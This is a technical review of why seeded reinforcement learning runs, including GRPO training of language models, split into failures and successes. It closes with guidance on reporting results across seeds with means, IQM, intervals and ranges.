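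| Seed | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 507000 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 508000 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 509000 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

None of the nine runs without the penalty stalled, including those of two simpler versions of the agent. This doesn't establish that removing the penalty kept seed 508000 from stalling, because O'Keeffe's training is not deterministic at a fixed seed, and a second run with the penalty might not have stalled either. Repeating an identical run changed the score by 0.079 on average and by 0.253 at most, and those repeats covered only the two least variable configurations.

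I still expect the penalty to matter on the small benchmark, since six of the nine runs used the substitution tools and all six scored at least 0.86. If three in eight runs typically stalled, all six would avoid stalling only 6% of the time. But the penalty cannot explain the split on the large benchmark, because the baseline there already ran without it.

### A robot that drifted from its demonstrations

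An older robot study, *SPIRE* (Zhou, Garg and colleagues, 2024), looks more closely at one failed run. It trained a simulated robot arm on assembly tasks, with a planner handling the simple movements and a learned policy handling the delicate ones. The policy learns first by imitating human demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing a step and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty, like the one in many GRPO setups, discourages it from drifting from the imitation policy.

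On Tool Hang, where the robot assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it, the five runs had success rates of 0%, 6%, 82%, 88% and 94%. Zhou and colleagues compared the training curves of the 88% run and the 0% run. The failed policy moved far from the imitation policy early in training. Its policy gradient loss was unusually large, and the penalty was too weak to counter it. SPIRE builds on DrQ-v2, in which that loss is the negative of the critic's estimate, so the critic's estimates may have exploded, as they did in Hussing and colleagues' experiments. This is only a guess, because Zhou and colleagues do not show the estimates.

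The drift came early enough to serve as a warning, but one failed run and one successful run are too few to show how reliable that warning is. Zhou and colleagues say that abrupt changes in the loss are frequent and vary in timing and size, so some successful runs probably had them too. Suppose that 40% of runs fail, and that every failed run and a third of successful runs drift early. A run that drifts early would then have a two-in-three chance of failing, and stopping every such run would also end a third of the runs that would have succeeded.

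An intervention by Zhou and colleagues bears on whether drift causes failure. When they removed the KL penalty, mean success on Tool Hang fell from 74.4% to zero, with all five runs failing. On Three Piece, another assembly task, it fell from 84.0% to 17.6%, with a standard deviation of 39.4, which is possible only if four runs scored zero and one scored 88%. So the penalty matters a great deal, but a run can occasionally succeed without it.

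The intervention does not explain why some runs failed despite the penalty. Another problem, such as a bad critic, may have caused those policies to drift away from the demonstrations and then fail.

The penalized Tool Hang runs in this comparison also did better than the five described above, which averaged 54%. The runs in this comparison had a standard deviation of only 11.8, so none of them can have scored below about 53%. They probably did better because they used a different practice schedule, which withholds the second step of the task until the policy is good at the first. Zhou and colleagues found that this schedule reduced the variation between runs, although the best run came from the ordinary schedule. The order of practice may therefore also have been part of the cause.

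### Dormant neurons

O'Keeffe's check for dormant neurons drew on *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), which proposed them as a reason networks lose the ability to learn. A neuron's score is the average size of its output over many inputs, divided by the average for its layer. The neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.1. For example, if the layer average is 2, a neuron that averages 0.1 scores 0.05 and counts as dormant.

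In DQN agents, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. Sokar and colleagues traced this mainly to moving targets, since DQN learns to match estimates that change as it learns. The share also rose in an image classifier when they kept shuffling the labels, but fell when the labels stayed fixed. It rose even when an agent trained on a fixed dataset, so the rise does not depend on the agent collecting its own data. When they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the share fell.

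Dormant neurons do little harm to an agent's current performance, but they may impair further learning. When Sokar and colleagues deleted them during training, performance did not change. A network with many dormant neurons got worse as it trained to copy a good agent, while a fresh network kept improving. The two networks also differed in many other ways, so dormancy may not be the cause. Their remedy, ReDo, gives dormant neurons new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which barely changes the network's output. ReDo raised average scores, especially when agents made many updates per step.

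None of this explains why seeds split. Sokar and colleagues averaged over five or ten runs per game or task and did not compare failed runs with successful ones. If dormant neurons build up in nearly every run, their presence cannot distinguish failed runs from successful ones, although their number or timing might. O'Keeffe's result also counts against dormant neurons as the explanation, at least for that agent. O'Keeffe compared each neuron with the most active one in its layer instead of the average, which should label more neurons dormant, and still found none.

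### What a line between two runs can show

If failed runs sit in a different basin from successful ones, there should be some obstacle between them. A common way to look for one is to blend the weights of two trained networks:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t between 0 and 1

The blend is one network at t = 0, the other at t = 1, and the average of their weights at t = 0.5. The researcher loads each blend into the agent, runs it without further training, and records the return. A dip in return means that policies partway along the line do worse than both original networks.

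In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used this method on four simulated movement tasks. They trained agents with TD3, an actor-critic method related to SAC, and for each task sampled 500 pairs of checkpoints from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs. They tested 100 blends per pair and averaged each blend's return over small random changes to its weights, because a single policy's return can be erratic. They counted a collapse wherever this average fell below 10% of the worse checkpoint's return.

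Blends of policies from different runs collapsed far more often than blends of policies from the same run, which hardly ever did. A smaller experiment with PPO on four Atari games showed the same pattern. Rahn and colleagues suggest that many policies from one run share a single basin, perhaps because each run specializes in one behavior. That would fit early commitment, but there is a much more mundane explanation for the dips between runs.

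The neurons in a hidden layer have no fixed order. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. One neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the two neurons changes the list of weights but not the policy. Halfway between the two lists, every weight is zero, so the network always outputs zero and the return could collapse, even though the policies at both ends are identical.

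Runs with different initial weights need not arrange their neurons in the same order. In supervised learning, performance commonly dips along the straight line between two networks' weights, even though both networks usually succeed. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight-line paths typically fail with raw weights but often work once differences in neuron order and similar symmetries are accounted for. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), a single reordering of neurons removed the barrier between two separately trained networks at nearly every stage of training. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that networks can also avoid the barrier if they share the early part of training, as checkpoints from one run do. Rahn and colleagues' contrast is therefore roughly what one would expect even if every run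 had learned the same behavior.

A dip in return along the straight line between a failed run and a successful one also doesn't rule out another path without a dip. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) treats connection by a straight line and connection by any path as separate problems. If return instead rises all the way along the line from the failed run to the successful one, the failed run is not at a local peak. Training might still miss the way up, since TD3 follows its critic's estimates rather than the true return.

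Rahn and colleagues did not compare failed runs with successful ones. The pairs they plotted had similar returns, and their measure of collapse would not work well for pairs with very different returns. If a failed run scores 50 and a successful one 3,000, a blend counts as a collapse only if it scores below 5, so blends along most of the path could score about 50 without being counted as collapses.

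### The terrain around trained policies

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped the return around trained PPO agents in 27 environments by changing the agents' weights in two random directions. For four environments they repeated the map with 18 new seeds, and the maps for each environment looked extremely similar. This counts against the idea that unlucky seeds end up where the return surface is unusually rough. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that seeds end up in different basins, since two separate peaks in return can have similar surroundings. Sullivan and colleagues centered each map on the agent's best checkpoint, so the maps would not show a later collapse.

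Sullivan and colleagues found cliffs, places where return holds steady or rises along the policy gradient and then drops sharply. They briefly trained agents from 12 checkpoints that faced a cliff and 12 that didn't. With A2C, return fell by 0.3% to 8.5% at the cliff checkpoints, depending on the settings, and usually rose at the others. With PPO, return changed by no more than 0.4% at either kind of checkpoint. They conclude that PPO handles cliffs better, but it may have avoided the drops in these tests because it barely changed the policy. A cliff could by chance turn a good run into a bad one, though these drops are far too small to produce a group of failed runs by themselves.

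A single update can cause larger drops. Rahn and colleagues applied 1,000 different updates to each of 600 policies, and for some policies up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return by more than half. In the cases they examined, the updated agent moved normally until a sudden misstep. These drops are another reason to average several late checkpoints, as Mohan and colleagues do, before labeling a run as failed.

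The training method also affects how fragile solutions are. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that policies from evolution strategies, which learn by testing random changes to the weights, tolerated disturbances 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's did, depending on the measure. The comparison includes only policies that had solved their task, so it doesn't explain why runs fail. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) argues that some failures occur because the return landscape is too jagged for policy optimization to work.

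One could test for basins directly by starting several runs from one early checkpoint, training until some fail and others succeed, and then resuming training from points on the lines between the failed and successful runs' weights. It would be good evidence of a boundary if the outcome switched sharply at some point on each line, and did so again with new random seeds. Starting from a shared checkpoint would also reduce the problem of neurons being ordered differently across runs.

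No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have interpolated between reinforcement learning runs that differ only in seed. The closest is *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), which interpolated between language models trained from the same base model by different methods. It reports that some pairs lie in a single basin and that a sharp barrier separates another pair. But it measured the probability the interpolated models gave to correct answers to math problems, not the reward they would earn for answers they generated themselves.

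## Seed effects in reinforcement learning on language models

Most of the agents discussed so far began with random weights. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts every seed from the same pretrained weights, which already encode grammar, facts and some arithmetic. This could make outcomes more uniform, since the model often has some chance of a right answer from the first step. But Bjorck and colleagues found in paired runs that training can diverge even from a shared start. In the language-model results, seeds split under some configurations and agree almost exactly under others.

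### Two high runs and two low ones on Countdown

In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines two to five given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They compared plain GRPO, GRPO with a fixed curriculum and GRPO with an adaptive curriculum. The fixed curriculum moves from two-number to five-number puzzles on a set schedule. The adaptive one tests the model every 100 steps, then speeds up, slows down or brings back easier puzzles. Every run lasted 1,600 steps with four sampled answers per prompt, and the final score is the average accuracy on 1,000 test puzzles.

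| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2% | 47.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 26.4% |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.5% | 41.9% | 19.2% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Adaptive curriculum | 45.8% | 58.9% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 42.4% |

Pant and colleagues call the plain GRPO results bimodal and attribute this to instability in GRPO's optimization. The gap between the two failed runs and the two successful ones accounts for more than 99% of the variance, but four runs are too few to establish the shape of a distribution. Two failures in four runs are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

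The two failed runs also had identical accuracy at every difficulty level, although Pant and colleagues state that they were separate runs with separately saved checkpoints. Models making independent mistakes would be unlikely to match so exactly, so both may have learned the same crude rule, such as always adding the numbers. That would fit the idea of a shared basin, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

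None of the eight curriculum runs fell below 19.2%. A simple explanation is that both curricula start with easy puzzles, which are more likely to give groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Pant and colleagues instead credit the adaptive curriculum's ability to respond when the model gets worse, but the fixed curriculum cannot respond and it avoided the floor too. The evidence that the curricula prevent failures is thin, since two failures in four runs against none in eight gives p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test. Seed 44 was also the weakest seed under both curricula, so they may have made that failure less severe rather than prevented it.

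In a follow-up test, Pant and colleagues repeated the best adaptive run, seed 43, with the breadth of its puzzle selection held fixed, and accuracy dropped from 58.9% to 26.2%. A single rerun can't show that the fixed breadth caused the drop, because plain GRPO ranged from 7.7% to 47.0% when only the seed changed. They present the test only as a diagnostic on one selected seed.

### A computer-use agent that learned a click, or didn't

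Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to repair specific mistakes of Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that chooses the next click or keystroke from a screenshot. On a copy of the job site Indeed, Holo3 never turned on the "Remote" filter because it treated the filter as already on. Their update combines reinforcement learning, through a GRPO term that makes harmful actions less likely, with a distillation term that trains Holo3 to copy the action that a second model, Claude, recommends.

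The score is the share of 21 new screens on which the agent makes the correct click. The untrained agent scored 0.05, and five training runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey had reported 0 successes out of 14 and concluded that training could not teach this click. They retracted that claim after the replication.

A two-group fit to the paper's ten runs put 40% of them in a lower group around 0.09 and 60% in an upper group around 0.80, and it described the data better than a one-group fit. The paper also says that Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample departs from a single peak, rejects a single peak, but the p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Two groups seem likely but not certain.

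The seed explained little of the variation in outcomes. Sahu and Pandey trained with the same eight seeds on each of three independently collected batches of data. On the Indeed click, the choice of batch explained 48% of the variance and the seed about 10%. Roughly a third was variation between runs that neither explained. One configuration, trained twice, scored 0.05 and then 0.86. Three batches are too few to estimate the batch effect precisely, but it makes sense that the data mattered, because the training sets were tiny. In a related test they had 7, 10 or 14 examples, so one more useful screen could matter a lot.

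Training also looked more stable when runs used subsamples of a single batch instead of independently collected batches. The standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and none of the 24 subsampled runs scored below 0.10, compared with three of the ten runs on independent batches.

Sahu and Pandey explain the split by the click's low starting probability. The untrained model made the click in only 1.4% of samples, so training had to build the behavior from almost nothing, which worked in some runs but not in others. This explanation fits poorly with their result on a different site, where the agent had to learn to stop after placing an order. By their measure, stopping started out far less likely than the click, yet five runs learned it with an average score of 0.97. They attribute this to the fact that stopping takes one fixed token, whereas a click needs precise coordinates. If so, starting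 probability is at most part of the explanation.

A second model, Fara-7B, learned the same click reliably. Sahu and Pandey conclude that the instability is specific to Holo3 and not a problem with clicking in general, but they trained Fara-7B by imitation alone, so the training method differed as well as the model.

### Training on coin flips

The largest set of published scores comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They trained language models by rewarding each answer with 1 or 0 according to a fair coin flip, regardless of what the answer was. Earlier work had found that such training can improve a model's accuracy, and they wanted to know what this reveals about the starting model. They mainly studied OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, and tested it on 200 synthetic arithmetic word problems.

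When fair coin flips determine the rewards, four answers might get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The opposite rewards are equally likely and would push the weights in exactly the opposite direction, so the average gradient is zero. The weights take something like a random walk, and a run improves if the walk happens to pass through a better policy.

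In one experiment, Mao and colleagues compared a checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining phase with one from 5 billion tokens into "mid-training", a later phase with more curated data. Each checkpoint generated answers, and then both learned from both sets. They did this 16 times, each time with new answers, coin flips and initial values for the trainable weights. Within each replicate, both checkpoints got the same answers and rewards.

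| Answers from | Model trained | Starting score | Range of final scores | Median | Mean | Runs that gained over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.5–9.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 1.5–80.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0–14.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2 of 16 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 10.5–57.0% | 19.0% | 27.2% | 6 of 16 |

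The scores in the second row have a long tail. Their mean gain of 4.5 points comes almost entirely from the one run that reached 80%. The other 15 runs averaged 13.9%, about where they started, and the median run lost two points. The fourth row looks more like two groups, with ten runs between 10.5% and 21.5%, one at 29% and five between 43% and 57%. Folding the fourth row's scores at the test's pivot leaves about 10% of their variance, well below the 25% threshold, compared with about 24% for the second row. With 16 runs per row, this is only weak evidence about the shapes of the distributions.

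This experiment also removed feedback through the data. The answers were fixed before training began, yet outcomes still ranged from 1.5% to 80%, so that feedback is evidently not necessary for a wide spread. (The updates were a simplified offline version of GRPO, and an uninformative reward gives noise unusual influence.)

The starting model also mattered, since the same answers and coin flips had little effect on the earlier checkpoint. Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that comparison, which used the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint changed more than the earlier one, counting both improvements and declines (p = 0.044). The evidence that it improved more is weaker.

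### A long tail more than a second peak

In another test, Mao and colleagues used GRPO with coin-flip rewards on a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which started at 20.5%. They ran 32 seeds for each of several prompt types. With real arithmetic questions, the mean fell to 14.0% and the median to 6.8%. Fifteen runs ended at 5% or below, and three gained more than ten percentage points, the best reaching 78%. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the mean fell to 17.5%, eight runs ended at 5% or below, and four ended between 35% and 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every run ended between 14.5% and 23%.

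The typical run got worse, and reporting only the best seed would have made a harmful procedure look like a great success. With real questions, many runs score near zero, many others stay near the starting score, and a few score far above it, so the scores don't form two distinct groups.

The same long tail appears across mid-training as a whole. Mao and colleagues ran eight coin-flip seeds at each of 12 mid-training checkpoints. Of the 96 final scores, 70 were below 25%. The other 26 were spread thinly, with three to five in each ten-point band from 30% to 90%. The middle bands hold too many of these runs for the higher scores to form a second peak.

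At some individual checkpoints, the scores appear to split into two groups. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, four runs ended between 2.5% and 17.5% and the other four between 59% and 77.5%. At each of two later checkpoints, three of the eight runs ended above 60% and the other five at 21% or lower. These splits may be real, but they are the most striking of 12 small samples, and scores at other checkpoints fill the range between the two groups.

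High scores were also often temporary. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50% at a scheduled evaluation, but only 15 finished at or above that level. In a separate test, Mao and colleagues rewarded correct answers for the first 50 steps, then assigned rewards by coin flip. Two of the five runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100, and ended at 1% and 3%. Under early commitment, a good start should sustain itself, but here the reward no longer favored correct answers, so nothing kept accuracy high.

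Some of the huge gains and losses may reflect a change in how the model writes its answers. The main scorer accepts a correct number even if the model ignores the requested answer format. Under a strict scorer, all 15 runs that ended above 50% score below 50%, and 11 of them score zero. Some models also answer a question and then invent another one, and the main scorer may pick up a number from the invented question. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining scores 2.5% by the main scorer but 41.5% if the scorer ignores the invented question and everything after it. Such writing habits can change suddenly, which would produce extreme scores without much change in arithmetic.

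### With correct rewards, a clearer split

Mao and colleagues also trained the checkpoints with rewards for correct answers, using four seeds each, and these results are more clearly bimodal than the coin-flip ones. They tested 22 checkpoints between 839 billion tokens and the end of pretraining, which made 88 runs. Of these, 21 ended at 20% or below, 65 at 50% or above, and only two in between.

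Pooling checkpoints of different quality explains only part of the split into two groups, because seeds also diverged at some individual checkpoints. All four runs reached 50% at 12 of the checkpoints, and all four stayed below 20% at one. At the other nine, some seeds ended above 50% and others at 20% or below. At 2,098 billion tokens, for example, the four runs scored 79.5%, 79.5%, 74% and 19%.

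Fifteen of the 21 low runs ended between 16.5% and 20%. All of them had started at 9% or lower, so they had learned something, but many seem to have gotten stuck at the same partial solution. That could be a local optimum or a plateau they would have left eventually. Every run stopped after 500 updates, so the scores don't show which.

Once mid-training began, the split nearly disappeared. At 11 of the 12 checkpoints, all four runs scored 95.5% or more. At the remaining checkpoint, 9 billion tokens in, one run reached 90.5% and the other three ended between 22.5% and 26.5%.

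### Seeds that agreed

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, by contrast, found that all three seeds gave the same outcome at each learning rate tested. In asynchronous GRPO, one set of processors generates answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while another set updates the current model. The copy is refreshed every S updates. The repeated runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on competition math with S = 32.

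| Learning rate | Outcome for all three seeds |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse at update 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at update 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at update 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at update 320 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁸ and three lower rates | Stable for 500 updates |

Before the collapse, the three seeds' average rewards stayed within 0.02 of each other. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, all three also had the same partial drop one batch early.

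Part of the agreement between seeds comes from coarse timing. The study dates a collapse by the first refreshed copy that shows it, so it cannot detect differences smaller than 32 updates. At the highest rate, the first refreshed copy had already collapsed, so the measurement could not show any difference between seeds. The agreement at 10⁻⁷ is more informative because the collapse came after ten refreshes in every run.

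Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a frequent split. If 30% of runs at each learning rate had a different outcome from the rest, three seeds would agree at any one rate 37% of the time, and at all eight rates about once in 2,800 experiments. A split could still exist close to the boundary, because no rate between 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ was tested with three seeds. In a narrow range between those values, which runs collapse might depend on chance.

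Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, also found close agreement across seeds. They compared GRPO with a modified version called VEPO on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using three paired seeds for each. VEPO's advantage in average accuracy on six math benchmarks was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 for the larger. These are differences between methods rather than scores of individual runs, but if one GRPO run had collapsed and its paired VEPO run had not, the difference for that pair would have been far larger than two points.

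However, several results in this area rest on only three to five runs per configuration, and so few runs can mislead. When Mao and colleagues tested coin-flip training with five seeds at each of three checkpoints, it produced large gains in 5 of 15 runs with groups of four answers and in none of 15 with groups of eight. In their earlier exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, the rates were similar, at 11.4% for groups of four and 10.9% for groups of eight.

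### What may separate stable from split training

These studies used very different numbers of answers per update. Mao and colleagues used four answers to a single prompt, while the asynchronous runs used eight answers to each of 256 prompts, or 2,048 in total. If answers were independent, the larger number would make the noise in each update about 23 times smaller relative to the signal. The asynchronous paper gives a similar explanation, in which the seed adds only noise that mostly averages out and a steady drift shared by all runs determines when they collapse. Pant and colleagues also used small batches, of 16 per processor. Larger batches are therefore a plausible reason for agreement between seeds, but the studies also differ in model, task and learning rate. A proper test would change only the batch size.

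The starting success rate should also matter, because it affects how many groups contain both right and wrong answers. With 500 groups of four, as in Mao and colleagues' runs, a constant success rate of 0.5% would give about ten such groups, a rate of 2% about 39, and a rate of 10% about 172. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' threshold of about 35 winning groups depends on the setup, but it suggests that runs with different seeds could easily have different outcomes when the starting success rate is a few percent.

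The prediction holds up well at the extremes. When Sahu and Pandey removed the distillation term and trained Holo3 with GRPO alone, all three seeds scored zero. The agent never learned to stop after placing an order, because the untrained agent never stopped on its own and so there was no success to reinforce.

The starting score predicts much less in the middle range. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints, at 462 and 839 billion tokens, both started at 3.5%. With correct rewards, the four runs from the first ended between 3.5% and 8.5%, while those from the second ended at 55%, 33.5%, 19.5% and 16.5%. In mid-training, the checkpoints at 9 and 13 billion tokens both started at 19%, but only one of four runs from the first succeeded, compared with all four from the second. These starting scores come from the model's single most likely answer to each question, whereas GRPO learns from random samples, so the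 two checkpoints could have had different success rates in training. Mao and colleagues prefer the explanation that checkpoints with the same score can differ in how much they can gain from further training.

The learning rate affects whether training is stable, but it may affect every seed in the same way. In the asynchronous study, the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to S, the time between refreshes. Above that limit, the time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320 without preventing it. At the lower rate, all three runs would have looked healthy at update 300. A higher learning rate increased the share of runs that failed in the bandit models, whereas in the asynchronous study it moved all the runs past the stability limit together. These results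 are compatible if updates are noisy in the bandit models and nearly deterministic in the asynchronous study.

### Loss of entropy

Exploration collapse has a standard measure in language models, the entropy of the next token:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Fu and colleagues note that entropy often falls during GRPO training, which can leave the model with only a few ways of reasoning. If all the sampled answers to a prompt become the same, the prompt stops contributing to the update. Runs whose answers lose variety at different points could then get stuck at different levels of skill.

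Fu and colleagues argue that total entropy is the wrong thing to preserve, because most possible answers to a math problem are wrong. They define effective entropy as the sum of −π ln π over correct answers only, where π is the probability of the whole answer. VEPO adds this quantity to GRPO's objective, which further reinforces correct answers that the model rarely produces.

Their measurements cast doubt on a simple link between entropy and success. VEPO and an ordinary entropy bonus both kept token entropy above that of plain GRPO, but the ordinary bonus raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points at both model sizes, while VEPO raised it by 2.2. Effective entropy also rises when the model gives more correct answers, so a higher value doesn't by itself show more variety. For a fairer comparison, Fu and colleagues took eight correct answers from each 7-billion-parameter model to each of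 441 problems and grouped them by strategy. VEPO's answers used an average of 2.68 strategies per problem, compared with 2.31 for GRPO's.

Plain GRPO had the lowest entropy of these three methods, yet there is no sign in the paired seeds that any of its runs failed, so low entropy alone is evidently not enough to split runs into successes and failures. A successful run also loses entropy as it becomes confident in right answers, so low entropy at the end of training could mean mastery or premature commitment. Comparing failed and successful runs of the same configuration before their scores separate would be more informative. If entropy fell first in the runs that later failed, and keeping it high prevented the failures, that would be good evidence for exploration collapse.

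### Splits without reinforcement learning

Some of the same instability appears in training without a reward. Sahu and Pandey used imitation alone to teach Holo3 to fill in a neglected field on a copy of a Shopify form. Five runs scored 0.22, 1.00, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.78 on nine test screens, so the lowest run got two screens right and the middle three got seven each. The one poor run may be the tail of an ordinary distribution, but it can't come from failed exploration, because imitation supplies the right action in every example.

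Imitation runs don't always vary like this. With only the distillation term, all three runs learned to stop after placing an order and scored 1.00. Five imitation runs on a harder task, writing a suitable headline in an empty field, all scored between 0.07 and 0.18. As in reinforcement learning, scores varied widely on a task of intermediate difficulty and were similar where nearly all runs succeeded or did badly.

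In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on synthetic tasks that required handling longer sequences than those seen in training. Performance could be bimodal across seeds, with some networks acquiring the skill and others not. The probability of success changed gradually with network size, even where results from a single seed suggested that the skill appeared suddenly at a certain size. In one case, larger networks were less likely to succeed, but performed better when they did.

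## How to report results across seeds

An average over seeds depends on both how often runs succeed and how well the successful runs perform. If one falls while the other rises, as with Zhao and colleagues' larger networks, the average could rise, fall or stay the same. Most reinforcement learning papers still report an average, usually with a shaded band or a ± figure. When some runs succeed and others fail, the choice of summary can determine whether readers learn of the failures.

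### Ten runs, five summaries

Take ten runs of one configuration on a scale from 0 to 1,000, of which seven score 900 and three score 0. The mean is 630, and the standard deviation, with the usual n − 1 in the denominator, is 435. Dividing that by √10 gives a standard error of 137. The median is 900. The interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, is 810. With more or fewer failures, the figures change as follows:

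| Failed runs out of ten | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 810 | 285 | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 720 | 379 | 120 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 630 | 435 | 137 | 900 | 810 |
| 5 | 450 | 474 | 150 | 450 | 450 |
| 7 | 270 | 435 | 137 | 0 | 90 |

If seven of ten runs score 900 and three score 0, the mean is 630, which could equally come from ten mediocre runs. The standard deviation is the same for three failures as for seven. The median stays at 900 until half the runs fail, and the interquartile mean (IQM) stays there until more than a quarter do, so a configuration with two failures in ten gets the same IQM as one with none. A configuration that works in only a quarter of a large number of runs gets an IQM of zero, the same as one that never works.

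The standard error is the easiest of these to misread. It measures uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as runs accumulate, however widely the runs differ. A thousand runs with the same 70/30 split would give 630 ± 13, which looks like close agreement between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood object to papers that use standard errors or confidence intervals as if they described the spread between runs. For the ten runs here, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is 319 to 941, and its upper end is higher than any of the ten scores.

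The IQM also depends on how runs are trimmed when their number isn't a multiple of four. With ten runs, dropping a quarter from each end means dropping 2.5 runs, which leaves the third failed run at half weight and gives (0.5 × 0 + 4.5 × 900) / 5 = 810. Dropping two whole runs from each end gives 750, and dropping three gives 900. A paper that reports an IQM for ten runs should state how it trimmed them.

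### What the IQM is for

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) for comparing algorithms over many tasks with only three to ten runs per task. Their main example was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with two to three hours of play per game. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small subsets of runs to see how much a published result could depend on luck. The usual summary, the median over games, took 50 to 100 runs to become reliable.

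The mean over games has a different weakness, which is that one game can dominate it. On a larger set of 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond, on a scale where an average human scores 1. That game alone adds about 0.9 to the mean. The IQM is much less sensitive to one extreme game because it pools the runs from all games before trimming. Detecting a given improvement also took far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

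Patterson and colleagues say the interquartile mean (IQM) is most useful across collections of environments, and that its designers told them this was the intention. In a collection of games, the bottom quarter consists largely of games that are nearly impossible for every algorithm, so dropping them is sensible. On a single task, the IQM drops the worst runs instead. Removing runs like those of the DQN agents that jumped off the cliff would only conceal a fault in the algorithm.

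Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show, for each threshold τ, the share of all runs on all tasks that score above τ. On a single task, a profile describes risk fairly well. For the ten runs in the example, the share is 70% at every threshold from 0 up to just below 900, and this long flat stretch makes the split obvious.

Pooling runs across tasks hides whether failures depend on the seed or the task. Suppose algorithm A fails in three of ten runs on each of ten tasks, while algorithm B fails in every run on three of the tasks and in none on the other seven. Both succeed in 70 of 100 runs, with the same mean, IQM and performance profile. But a user of B can learn which tasks to avoid, while every new run of A has a 30% chance of failing.

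Agarwal and colleagues' interval for the IQM would distinguish the two algorithms. Their stratified bootstrap randomly resamples runs with replacement within each task, recomputes the IQM, and repeats this many times. For B, every resample gives an IQM of 810. For A, the middle 95% of the IQMs would range from about 650 to 900. The method works less well on one task with few runs, because it assumes that the sample resembles the true distribution. Five successful runs with identical scores would produce an interval of zero width, even if the configuration fails 30% of the time.

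Other intervals for the mean can fail in the same way. Patterson and colleagues took ten DQN runs on Puddle World that all happened to be good and computed several supposed 95% intervals. Four of the intervals they plotted missed the true mean. A more cautious method captured it, but its intervals were so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm required up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

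Sahu and Pandey argued that a mean and standard deviation would be the wrong summary of results that form two groups, then used the interquartile mean (IQM) for the ten runs of their computer-use agent. The IQM was 0.56, which lies between the two peaks as a mean would, so it has much the same problem. Its interval, from 0.19 to 0.81, does at least show how uncertain the result is.

### Ranges and individual curves

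Tanaka and Mahmood's own measure is the range of the middle 90% of runs:

range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

For the ten runs, the range is (900 − 0) / 1,000, or 90%. It includes both groups, unlike the band of one standard deviation around the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest 5% as a rough standard because it was the widest range they saw in supervised training.

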